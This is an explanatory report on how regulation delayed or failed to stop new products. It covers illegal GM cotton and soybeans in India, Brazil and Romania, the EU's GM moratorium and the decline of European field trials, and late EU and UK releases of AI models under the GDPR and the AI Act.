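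India's first GM crop, Bt cotton, also reached farmers before it was approved. It carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant toxic to bollworms, cotton's main pest. In June 2001, Monsanto's Indian partner, the seed company Mahyco, applied to sell it, and the regulator told the company to repeat its field trials. Officials then learned that a smaller company, Navbharat, was already selling cotton with the same gene, marketing it as an ordinary hybrid.

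On 18 October the regulator ordered the state of Gujarat to uproot and burn the crop and compensate the farmers. Gujarat replied that the crop covered about 11,000 acres and that farmers had already picked it twice. On 31 October the regulator settled for having the state buy the remaining cotton and destroy the seed, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001).

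India approved Mahyco's Bt cotton on 26 March 2002, one day after a farmers' rally demanded it. Herring (2010), in *Epistemic brokerage in the bio-property narrative*, calls the approval "largely a fait accompli", since two big cotton-growing states, Gujarat and Maharashtra, had already given in to farmers and allowed the crop. By then farmers had been growing unapproved Bt cotton for three years. Navbharat's Bt cotton remained illegal but spread faster than the approved one.

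| Year | Approved Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 57% |
| 2003 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 74% |
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 62% |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 61% |
| 2006 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 31% |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 16% |

The areas come from Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha (2011), in *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India*. They estimated the illegal areas from industry and press reports and surveyed 160 Gujarat growers about the 2003/04 season. Illegal hybrid seed cost 23% less than legal seed and yielded at least as much.

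Unlike the soybeans, the cotton plants were hybrids, whose saved seed loses some of its vigour and pest resistance. Producing fresh hybrid seed requires the right parent plants and workers to pollinate each flower by hand. Many of the people producing it illegally had once grown seed under contract for Navbharat. A product can therefore escape regulation even if its users can't easily copy it, provided that enough skilled people can.

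Researchers disagree about how far the state could have stopped them. *Stealth seeds* (Herring, 2007), which compares India with Brazil, describes an "anarchic agrarian capitalism" beyond the control of companies and governments. Ramaswami and colleagues reply that Gujarat could have policed a limited number of seed producers and dealers instead of millions of farmers, but chose not to because the seed was popular. They point out that illegal seed was much rarer in neighbouring Maharashtra, which produced no hybrid seed and was home to Mahyco's joint venture with Monsanto. Their argument is persuasive for hybrids, but it does not apply to soybeans, which any grower can multiply.

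Legal seed overtook illegal seed across India in 2006. State governments had just capped the price of legal seed, which halved what Mahyco's joint venture could charge, and farmers had more approved hybrids to choose from. Illegal seed stayed dominant in Gujarat, where it covered 60% of the cotton area of 200 surveyed growers in 2007. Better and cheaper legal seed probably did more to shrink the illegal market than the order to burn the crop.

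Regulators had extensively tested the gene in the illegal cotton. Ramaswami and colleagues worried more about pest resistance, because saved seed may produce less of the toxin and allow the hardiest bollworms to survive. Farmers are supposed to slow resistance by planting some ordinary cotton nearby, but hardly any of those surveyed did, whether their Bt seed was legal or not.

A later Indian case shows that approval does not always follow widespread planting. Monsanto withdrew its application for a herbicide-tolerant cotton in 2016 in a dispute over royalties, and farmers planted it anyway. With an election coming, the government did little to stop them, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Why isn't India's government arresting farmers using unapproved herbicide-tolerant GMO cotton seeds?* (2018). The head of a seed industry federation later estimated that the crop covered about 20%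 of India's cotton area (Telangana Today's *Illegal HtBt cotton acreage continues to rise*). Dealers were still selling the seed without approval in February 2026 (Bizz Buzz's *Industry urges farmers to avoid illegal cotton seeds*, 2026). Most of the seed came from Gujarat, but Maharashtra planted the most, so illegal planting can spread to a state even if the seed is produced elsewhere.

### Romania's soybeans and Europe's maize

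Romania banned Roundup Ready, the soybean that Brazil could not keep out. Romanian farmers had grown it legally since about 1999, and in 2006 they planted 137,300 hectares, more than two-thirds of the country's soybean area. The European Union allowed imports of the soybean but not its cultivation, so growers had to stop when Romania joined in January 2007, and the official area that year was zero (Pamfil and Badea, in *Difficulties drafting the GMO legislation according to the EU acquis*).

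Some Romanian farmers probably kept growing GM soybeans. Ciobanu (2007) reported in *GM Crops Unearthed, But Not Uprooted* that Greenpeace found illegal GM soybeans and maize on 110 hectares that year. The Black Sea's *Scale of illegal GM cultivation in Romania lacks scrutiny* adds that Romania's average soybean yield was higher in 2011 than in 2006, which an industry-friendly expert calls impossible with conventional seed. But comparing two harvests proves little, because weather alone can produce a difference of 17%. Farmers certainly did not return to open planting on the Brazilian scale.

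Romanian farmers could save and replant the same seed and had the same reasons to like it, so those conditions do not explain the different outcome. Enforcement explains much more of it. Romania's agriculture ministry carried out 1,883 inspections of soybean and maize growers in 2007. Growers of GM crops had needed individual authorization since 2006, so officials presumably knew where the crops were grown. The government was also adopting EU law as a new member, whereas Brazil's government was divided over whether it wanted the ban.

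Romania complied with the ban on growing GM soybeans and had to spend more on imports as a result. Between 2006 and 2008, its imports of soybeans and soybean meal rose more than fourfold in tonnage and from $26 million to $211 million in value. Most of the imported soy was GM, so the ban moved cultivation abroad without removing GM soy from Romanian farms.

GM maize was easier to hold back across the EU, which in 2008 allowed farmers to grow only one GM event, the insect-resistant MON810. Farmers generally buy new hybrid maize seed each year, so governments can act against sellers instead of searching every field. USDA also reported in 2008 that land-rental contracts, threats from neighbours and intimidation by campaigners discouraged many farmers who wanted to plant the approved maize. Seven of the leading maize-producing countries had announced bans on growing GM maize by then, according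 to Greenpeace's *Romania says 'No' to GE with Monsanto maize ban* (2008).

| Case | Who could multiply the seed | Official response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans in southern Brazil | Any grower | Few prosecutions, then decrees | Most of the state's crop, then legal |
| Bt cotton in Gujarat | Skilled seed producers | State tolerated it | Illegal seed still dominant in 2007 |
| Herbicide-tolerant cotton in India | Skilled seed producers | Little enforcement | About 20% of area, still unapproved |
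| Soybeans in Romania after 2006 | Any grower | 1,883 inspections in the first year | Officially zero |
| GM maize in most of the EU | Mainly seed companies | One event allowed, many national bans | Little or no planting |

Easy copying makes a ban hard to enforce, but Romania shows that enforcement is still possible. A government has the best chance if it acts while offenders are few or already known, and if it is willing to anger them. Brazil and Gujarat waited until the growers were an important group of voters.

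### Argentina's policy of following Europe

While Argentine soybeans were being smuggled into Brazil, Argentina was refusing to approve other GM crops that its own regulators had found safe. Under its "mirror policy", it approved an event for planting only if the European Union had also approved it, as it had Roundup Ready soybeans. According to *Argentina Biotechnology Annual 2005*, a USDA report (Yankelevich, 2005), one agency assessed environmental effects, another assessed food safety, and a third checked whether export markets had approved the event.

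Argentina had good reason to be careful, since only 2% of its soybean harvest stayed in the country unprocessed and its crushing plants exported almost all of the meal they made from the rest. But the policy let European delays hold up Argentine farmers. They waited 12 years for one crop, according to a ministry official quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Argentina cuts GM red tape* (2013). Even when a country's regulators are quick and its farmers are willing, approval delays in its strictest large export market can determine when farmers get a new crop.

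Argentina first broke with the policy when it approved a herbicide-tolerant maize before Europe had, and exporters protested. In 2007 it tried a compromise for a maize that combined two traits: dealers could sell the seed only to farmers who swore to keep the harvest in Argentina (All About Feed, *Argentina bypasses EU by tracking GM corn*, 2007). Argentina has since moved faster, approving thirteen events in late 2024 and 2025 (Yankelevich, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, 2025), although it delayed HB4 wheat until Brazil had approved it.

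The risk behind the old policy remains. Argentina and China have approved soybeans with the HB4 trait, but the EU has not (UkrAgroConsult, *Argentine soybeans may be banned in the EU due to GM*). In April 2026 the Netherlands rejected at least two cargoes of Argentine soybean meal over unapproved GM material (Buenos Aires Times, *Netherlands rejects Argentina soy meal cargoes over GMO issue*). S&P Global reported that Argentine export prices for meal fell to their lowest in almost two months relative to Chicago futures. Argentina's government disputes the Dutch detection method (The Cattle Site, *EU flags banned GMOs in Argentine, Brazilian soymeal*).

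## Where crop biotechnology research went when Europe slowed approvals

Slow European approvals held up farmers in Argentina and also affected research in Europe. Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved almost no new GM crops, and companies and institutes gave up most of their European field trials. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved its plant-biotechnology headquarters to the United States. But much of the laboratory research stayed in Europe, and slow approval was only one of several reasons for the losses.

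### The moratorium and the WTO case

The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing. They did this without passing a law, so the pause became known as the de facto moratorium. It ended in May 2004, when the EU approved Syngenta's Bt-11 maize for human consumption.

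Before the moratorium, the United States sold the EU about $300 million of maize a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010) reports that sales then fell to less than a tenth of that, because American farmers were growing varieties that Europe had not approved. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina filed a complaint against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules let a country control food imports for health reasons, but only if the controls have a scientific basis and the approval procedure does not involve "undue delay".

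In September 2006 the WTO panel found that, despite the EU's denials, a moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, and that the EU had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in the case. It also ruled against six member states that had banned crops the EU had already approved, because they had not based the bans on proper risk assessments. The panel rejected most of the other claims, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case history from the Office of the US Trade Representative.

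The ruling did not require the EU to change its approval system. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008 but agreed with the EU a month later to suspend the arbitration. According to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU was still filing status reports that month, and member states' votes on new authorizations were still ending in "no opinion".

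European farmers gained very little from the WTO ruling. The next crop they were allowed to plant, in 2010, was Amflora, a BASF potato with altered starch whose developer had applied in 1996. In 2018 the EU grew GM crops on 120,990 hectares, 95% of it in Spain and the rest in Portugal, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020). All of it was MON810 maize, which the EU had approved in 1998. By 2023 the area had fallen to about 46,000 hectares, according to The Non-GMO Report (2024), a trade publication critical of GM crops. In 2015 the EU changed its law to let member states ban cultivation on their own territory, which gave national bans a firmer legal basis than they had before the WTO case.

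### Two collapses in field trials

Developers could still run field trials during the moratorium, because a trial only needs permission from the country where it takes place. But they run many trials to collect data for an application to sell the crop, and those trials are worth much less if nobody is deciding on applications.

| Year | Field-trial notifications in the EU |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 264 |
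| 1998 | 254 |
| 2001 | 61 |
| 2002 | 56 |
| 2007 | 111 |
| 2009 | More than 100 |
| 2014–2018 | About 10 a year |

The figures for 1997, 2002 and 2007 are from the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008). Those for 1998 and 2001 are from a *Nature Biotechnology* report that GMWatch reposted as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*. The 2009 figure is from WATTAgNet's *EU researching fewer new genetically modified plants* (2012), and the last figure is from Ichim. Coverage varies slightly between sources, but not enough to affect the trend.

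*A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) attributes the 76% fall in field trials between 1998 and 2001 mainly to the moratorium, and also mentions public rejection of GM crops. A Commission survey of companies and research bodies supports both explanations. About 22% of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling GM research projects, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. Others cited low public acceptance and doubts that the product would sell. Two-thirds of the large companies had cancelled at least one project.

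A worldwide loss of interest cannot explain the fall in European trials. American authorities recorded 1,141 permits and notifications in 2002, their highest total, the same year the EU reached its low. The American system counts each year of a trial separately, while a European notification often covers several years, so only the trends are comparable. By 2007 the American total had fallen to 867, though it should have risen if Europe's lost trials had simply moved to the United States.

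European trials partly recovered after 2002, though some of the increase came from the EU's enlargement. Countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 accounted for 31 of the 111 trial notifications in 2007, including 14 in Romania. The older members had about 80, less than a third of the 1997 peak.

The second collapse began around 2010, six years after the moratorium ended. Ichim reports a fall of 89% over eight years. In the first five months of 2012, developers submitted 41 applications, but 30 of them were in Spain, and only 10 involved plants with new or improved traits. Most of the others tested plants that companies had already developed.

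Public opposition probably contributed more to the second collapse than to the first. In EU surveys, support for GM food fell from 50% in 1996 to 26% in 2010, although the EU had gained members in between. Protesters also destroyed trials. The Commission's 2008 review found that vandalism had ended many of them and that small companies were less able to afford the losses or the security. Reported worry about GM ingredients was much lower by 2019, although that survey asked the question differently. Trials had still not recovered by then.

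### BASF moves its headquarters

In January 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of BASF Plant Science from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina, and stop developing crops intended only for European farmers. Stefan Marcinowski, a board member, blamed "a lack of acceptance for this technology in many parts of Europe" among consumers, farmers and politicians (DW's *Giving in?* (2012)). Peter Eckes, the unit's president, also cited regulation, saying neither the political climate nor "the regulatory conditions" suggested GM plants could succeed commercially in Europe (ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012)).

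BASF's move eliminated about 140 jobs at the German and Swedish sites, though the company expected to transfer many of the staff to the United States, Berlin or Belgium. eFeedLink (2012) reported that staff at Limburgerhof would fall from 157 to 11 and that two smaller sites, at Gatersleben in Germany and Svalöv in Sweden, would close. A month later BASF (2012) announced a $33 million expansion in North Carolina, with laboratories, greenhouses and offices for plant biotechnology and insect control.

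BASF kept some of its research in Europe. The 2012 plan concentrated it in Raleigh, Ghent and Berlin, according to Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America*. BASF (2013) still described Limburgerhof as the home of its research on fungus-resistant soybeans, a crop mainly for the Americas. In the same statement, BASF announced that it would stop seeking European approval for three GM potatoes because of regulatory uncertainty and threats to destroy its fields. It also closed six field sites in the American Midwest after dropping a project on more nutritious maize.

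In 2016 BASF cut its plant-biotechnology staff from about 700 to 350. It put the losses at 180 jobs in Europe and 140 in North America, and said it was dropping projects with "extremely high technical challenges" (BASF, 2016). Europe therefore still had at least 180 of these jobs four years after the headquarters left. The 2016 cuts had more to do with disappointing research than with regulation, since they affected both continents.

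### What left Europe and what stayed

| Activity | What happened in Europe | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Shrank at BASF, but much of it stayed | Partly to North Carolina |
| Field testing | Fell by more than 90% from its 1997 peak | Some to Argentina and, after Brexit, the UK; no matching rise in the US by 2007 |
| Commercial launch | Very few crops after 1998 | European companies launched in the Americas |
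| Company headquarters | BASF Plant Science left in 2012 | Raleigh |

Field testing declined most. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024) found 11 countries whose scientists did laboratory research on GM or gene-edited plants but ran no field trials. France's last GM field trial was in 2013, although no law forbids such trials, and French researchers and companies moved trials to the UK and Argentina. Germany's trials ended in 2017, which Ricroch and colleagues attribute to a political choice by the government rather than to regulation.

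Ricroch and colleagues also write that large German companies moved their research centres out of the EU because the European market had rejected GM crops. BASF's statements show that this was only partly true of BASF. Belgium also kept laboratories after most field trials stopped. In 2003 its biotechnology industry halted its trials and told the government that it would submit no more applications until the law was clear, and it has submitted very few since (Belgian Biosafety Server's *Notification of field trials with GM plants in Belgium*). In 2012 BASF chose Ghent as one of its three main research sites.

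Public money also kept some scientists at work. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* describes 50 projects from 2001 to 2010, many of which studied the safety and environmental effects of GM crops rather than developing new varieties.

Commercial launches did not really move, because European companies had been developing crops for American farmers from the start. Syngenta sold Viptera in the United States, and StarLink also came from a European company. BASF's largest plant-biotechnology project, a partnership with Monsanto, produced a drought-tolerant maize that American regulators cleared in 2011. These companies needed European approval mainly so that importers would accept the harvest.

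Mergers make headquarters a poor measure of where research takes place. When Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, the largest American seed company became German-owned, but its laboratories and fields stayed where they were. Competition authorities made Bayer sell much of its own seed business, which BASF bought. Counting research by headquarters would show Europe gaining in 2018, even though European approval had not become any easier.

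Patent totals don't show where crop research went either. The European Patent Office received 5,724 biotechnology applications in 2015 and 8,203 in 2025, but those counts include medicines and other non-farming uses. Companies also apply for patents where they want to protect a product, and that may be far from where it was invented.

### What it costs to bring a trait to market

Lheureux and Menrad estimate that a GM crop takes 8 to 12 years of research and development before it goes on sale. The most quoted cost figures come from two surveys that CropLife International, the industry association, commissioned from consultancies. Phillips McDougall carried out the first in 2011 and AgbioInvestor the second in 2022. An academic study by Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2007) estimated only the cost of complying with regulation, for insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant maize.

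| Study | Total cost per trait | Time | Cost of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips McDougall (2011) | $136 million | 13.1 years | $35.1 million (26%) |
| AgbioInvestor (2022) | $115 million | 16.5 years | $43.2 million (38%) |
| Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2007) | Not estimated | Not estimated | About $6 million to $15 million |

The academic estimate is less than half of either industry figure. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in costs, since later products probably needed approval in more countries. CropLife also argues for lighter regulation, so it has a reason to count costs broadly. The academic study isn't fully independent either, because it relied on the companies' own records.

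Regulation's share of the total rose between the two surveys largely because other costs fell, from about $101 million to $72 million. Spending on regulation rose by 23% while American consumer prices rose by about 30%, so if neither survey adjusted for inflation, the real cost of regulation barely changed. In both surveys, most of the money was spent on finding and developing the trait.

Even so, a cost that is the same for every crop is much easier to recover on a widely grown one. Suppose a company earns $10 a hectare each year from a trait after its other expenses. It would recover $43.2 million in about five months on 10 million hectares of maize. On 100,000 hectares of a minor crop, it would need 43 years, more than twice the life of a patent. Each extra country that requires its own application lengthens both periods, but only the minor crop becomes unprofitable.

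European trials became more concentrated on maize. The Commission's 2008 review shows that maize rose from 26% of notifications in 1991–2001 to 57% in 2001–2007, while sugar beet fell from 16% to 1% and oilseed rape from 21% to 3%. Cost alone can't explain the shift, because oilseed rape is a major European crop.

The evidence that approval costs favoured large companies is weaker. Large companies already filed 65% of notifications in 1991–2001, while companies with fewer than 500 employees filed 6%. Large companies' share rose from about 35% in 2003 to almost 80% by 2007, while the share from universities and public institutes fell from roughly half to 15%. The Commission suggested that trials had become too expensive for smaller organizations. It also suggested that vandalism had driven some out and that public scientists had moved to newer subjects. By 2022–23 the public sector was running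 most of the 187 trials that Ricroch and colleagues found worldwide. Approval costs probably helped large companies keep control of the commercial market, but they did not exclude public institutes from field research.

### Gene editing as a test of easier approval

If slow approval drove research away, easier approval should bring some of it back. Europe has tried this once before. In 2003 the Commission's researchers expected new laws on labelling and tracing to produce a surge of field trials. The number of trials doubled between 2002 and 2007, but it stayed below half its earlier peak and then collapsed.

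Gene editing, the current test, changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place and often leaves no foreign gene behind. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law on GM organisms covers gene-edited plants. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a separate regulation for plants from "new genomic techniques", meaning making targeted changes to a plant's own genes or inserting genes from plants it could cross with.

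The regulation creates two categories, NGT-1 and NGT-2. NGT-1 plants have a small number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like ordinary plants. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorization and a GM label. At the European Parliament's request, herbicide-tolerant plants and plants that produce insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1, according to *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Europe Sun's reprint of the Parliament's press release. Herbicide tolerance and insect resistance made up 53% of the traits in European field trials between 1991 and 2001, so the easier route excludes the kinds of crop that companies once tested most.

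The new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. The European Commission confirms that gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules until then. The Commission still has to write the detailed legislation (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). As of December 2026, there is no evidence yet of the new rules' effects, only of how developers have acted in anticipation. All the gene-edited plants in the EU trials that Ricroch and colleagues examined would qualify as NGT-1, possibly because laboratories were already avoiding plants that would be harder to sell.

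England started earlier, with the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act of March 2023, which took plants whose changes could have arisen through traditional breeding out of the GM regime. Developers no longer need formal approval for field trials of these plants, and the rules for marketing them took effect in November 2025. The German campaign group Testbiotech counts about 100 trials of gene-edited and similar plants in Europe, including the UK, since 2016 in *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026). Its undated *Field trials of plants derived from new genetic engineering* puts the EU's share at about 60, which leaves about 40 at most for the UK and Switzerland.

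If nearly all of those trials were in the UK after it left the EU in 2020, the UK had six or seven a year, about as many as the whole EU. Testbiotech, which opposes deregulation, agrees that British trials increased after the rules changed. But the UK had 209 notifications of GM trials between 1991 and 2001, or about 19 a year, so the increase is small by the standards of the 1990s.

The Act also cannot explain all of the British trials. Ricroch and colleagues cite a barley trial that the Crop Science Centre in Cambridge announced in April 2022, almost a year before Parliament passed the Act. The trial also included conventional GM barley, which the Act does not exempt. British institutes were therefore willing to run trials under the old rules, although the government had already started easing those rules.

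Easier approval has so far helped field testing, the activity that left most readily. It will take longer to find out whether it also brings back company laboratories, because English farmers can grow a gene-edited crop, but its developer may still want to sell the harvest in the EU, which until July 2028 requires approval under the same GM rules that BASF gave up on in 2013.

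## Late releases of AI models in the EU and the UK

AI companies have also launched products late in Europe, or not at all, even though no European authority had to approve their models first. The fullest count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. It covers 375 releases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

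### How GovAI counted

GovAI compared each release in the EU and the UK with the same release in the United States. Its percentages combine models that arrived late with models that never arrived, so they measure how often Europeans had to wait or go without, but not how long they waited. GovAI then used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each delay or missing release, and acknowledged that other causes may have contributed.

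GovAI found 68 late releases. A model that came late to both the EU and the UK probably counts twice, since 11% and 7% of the 375 models are about 41 and 26, which add up to nearly 68. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. If each of the 375 models could have launched in both markets, the 56 attributed mainly to regulation are about 7.5% of 750 possible launches.

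GovAI calls these attributions tentative. Much of the public evidence comes from the companies, which may prefer to blame a regulator than admit that a product was not ready, so 56 could be too high. Press coverage has also simplified the result. Markeviciute blames data-protection rules for the whole 11% in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, although that figure includes cases with other causes.

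Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. Delays generally became rarer over time, and GovAI found none among models released publicly in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies had become more commercial and better at compliance, and that regulators had clarified how the law applies. But in the same months, developers gave several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, only to selected organizations. The count excludes these models, so the absence of delays does not mean that Europeans could use every model. GovAI adds that American national security policy, including the export controls of 2026, may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than regulation.

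The best-known delays lasted from ten weeks to a year and a half. The examples below come from GovAI, Fortune (2025) and TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Some are features built on a model rather than models themselves, so GovAI may not have counted them.

| Product | Company | Launch in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, web app | Anthropic | 71 days after the US |
| AI Overviews, summaries above search results | Google | Nine months after the US, at first in only eight countries |
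| Chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | Meta | 18 months after the US |
| Llama 4 | Meta | Left out of the initial release |
| Sora, a video generator | OpenAI | Launched elsewhere in late 2024, still missing from the EU and UK in January 2025 |

### Why companies waited without needing permission

GovAI identifies data protection as the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK kept a very similar law when it left the EU. Neither law requires a company to get approval before launching a model. A company needs a legal ground for using personal data, but it decides for itself which ground applies, and a regulator may later disagree.

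Two of these grounds matter for training AI. One is consent, which means asking each person. The other is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use the data without consent, provided it has a lawful purpose, needs the data for that purpose, and does not override people's rights. Meta relied on legitimate interest in May 2024, when it told Facebook and Instagram users that it would train its Llama models on their posts dating back to 2007 unless they objected.

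According to *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025), the campaign group noyb complained to 11 national regulators on 6 June, and Meta paused the plan on 14 June at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. The Irish regulator referred the legal questions to the European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators coordinate. The board published its opinion on 17 December, six months after the pause. In it, the board explained how a company could rely on legitimate interest, but left each national regulator to judge individual models.

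Meta had also paused in the UK, but announced on 13 September, three months later, that it would go ahead there. It had made it simpler for users to object and given them more time to do so. The British regulator did not formally approve the plan, and Meta must still be able to show that it complies. The two laws were nearly the same, so the outcomes differed because the British regulator made its position clear sooner. GovAI likewise attributes the EU's higher rate of delays to slower clarification by regulators, as well as tougher enforcement.

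Arnal counts up to 46 authorities that could interpret the GDPR differently: 27 national ones, 16 in the German states, and those of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. They sometimes reach different decisions about the same product. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, Italy's regulator blocked it, while the French and Spanish regulators opened investigations. Italy had also blocked ChatGPT in 2023. According to *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024), the regulator accused OpenAI of collecting personal data unlawfully and of failing to check users' ages. It later lifted the ban.

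A company that guesses wrong can lose far more than it gains by launching early. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum GDPR fine at 4% of annual turnover. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €100 billion might earn an extra €50 million by launching three months early. Its maximum fine would be €4 billion, so the early launch would be profitable on average only if the chance of that fine were below 1.25%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, which raises the break-even chance, but the company may also have to withdraw the product. According to the board's opinion, training a model on unlawfully processed data can also make the model's later use unlawful, and a developer cannot easily remove the data from a trained model.

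Meta's position was close to that of a seed company deciding whether to launch before China has approved its trait. In both cases the launch is lawful, or at least arguably lawful, where it happens, and the company waits because it may lose money if it guesses wrong. But the seed company knows it is waiting for China's approval, while Meta had no application pending in Europe and so no date to expect an answer.

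### Caution or pressure on lawmakers

Many European policymakers suspected that the companies were slowing their launches to make a political point, according to the think tank CEPA. The companies replied that they were being prudent. A company would delay and blame the law whether it was being cautious or trying to embarrass a regulator, so its public statements do not reveal its motive.

Meta fits the suspicion best. In July 2024, a month after pausing its training plan, it said it would withhold its most powerful models from the EU because of what it called unpredictable regulation (AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024)). In September it drafted an open letter, signed by more than 50 companies, that called for a more modern GDPR and warned that Europeans would otherwise miss out on new technology. Llama is also free to download, so withholding it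 loses Meta less revenue than withholding a paid chatbot would.

Yet Meta also had more to fear than its rivals. It wanted to train on its own users' posts, which is the practice in dispute. Arnal reports that the Irish regulator accounted for 87% of GDPR fines across the EU, according to its 2023 annual report, and that most of them fell on Meta. Either explanation would therefore predict a rate of delays about as high as Meta's.

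The timing of launches is better evidence. A company using delay as pressure would be expected to wait for a concession from lawmakers, while a cautious one would launch once its lawyers were satisfied. Press reports linked the absence of ChatGPT's voice mode from the EU to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions, but Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, points out that the ban covers only workplaces and schools. OpenAI released the feature across the EU in October 2024 without any change in the law. It seems to have been checking its legal position, though the release also suggests that the legal obstacle was never large.

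Pressure would also have been most useful while lawmakers were reconsidering the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone parts of the AI Act and make the data rules easier for AI developers. Negotiations were still under way in May 2026. If companies had been delaying releases to put pressure on lawmakers, they should have continued during those months, but GovAI found no delays in that period. The companies might have felt they had already won, since the proposal gave them some of what they wanted.

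GovAI found greater barriers for products that handle images, audio and live video than for text products. This suggests that companies were being legally cautious rather than trying to make headlines. Faces and voices are obviously personal data, so lawyers would worry about them more, while a company that wanted headlines would do better to withhold its main chatbot. Internal records of when lawyers cleared each launch would be more conclusive, but companies do not publish them. On the available evidence, caution explains most of the delays, though Meta may also have wanted headlines.

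### What the AI Act requires

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. The Act's main duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, so they covered only ten months of the eight-year dataset, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. These duties require every provider to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and comply with EU copyright law. Providers whose models were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to meet them.

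The Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026), providers must test the model by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and its hardware from intruders, and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

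Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model (with access to the source code if necessary) and order changes. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before that it can open talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting promises legally binding. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to answer questions.

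A provider does not need a licence to release a model. It has to notify the AI Office but does not have to wait for a reply. The model stays legal until the Commission acts, so a delay at the AI Office leaves it on sale, whereas a delay in crop regulation keeps a GM crop off the market. For example, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, judged in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that about 20 models still had no public summary of their training data when enforcement began. An incomplete dossier would have kept a GM crop off the market.

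The Commission's power to evaluate a model before its release, which Stan reported in August, comes closest to a licence. But the Commission has to decide to use it on a particular model, and a provider that hears nothing can launch. Providers also do not have to sign the code of practice that the Commission offers as a way to show compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Meta has not signed it. Christoph expects companies that have not signed to face more questions from the Commission.

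The GDPR does not require a licence for AI models either, but it still delayed releases. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that GovAI's researchers warned that enforcement of the AI Act could do the same. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are enforced by the Commission, which should help because providers do not have to guess how 27 national regulators will interpret them.

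### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor how their models are used. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

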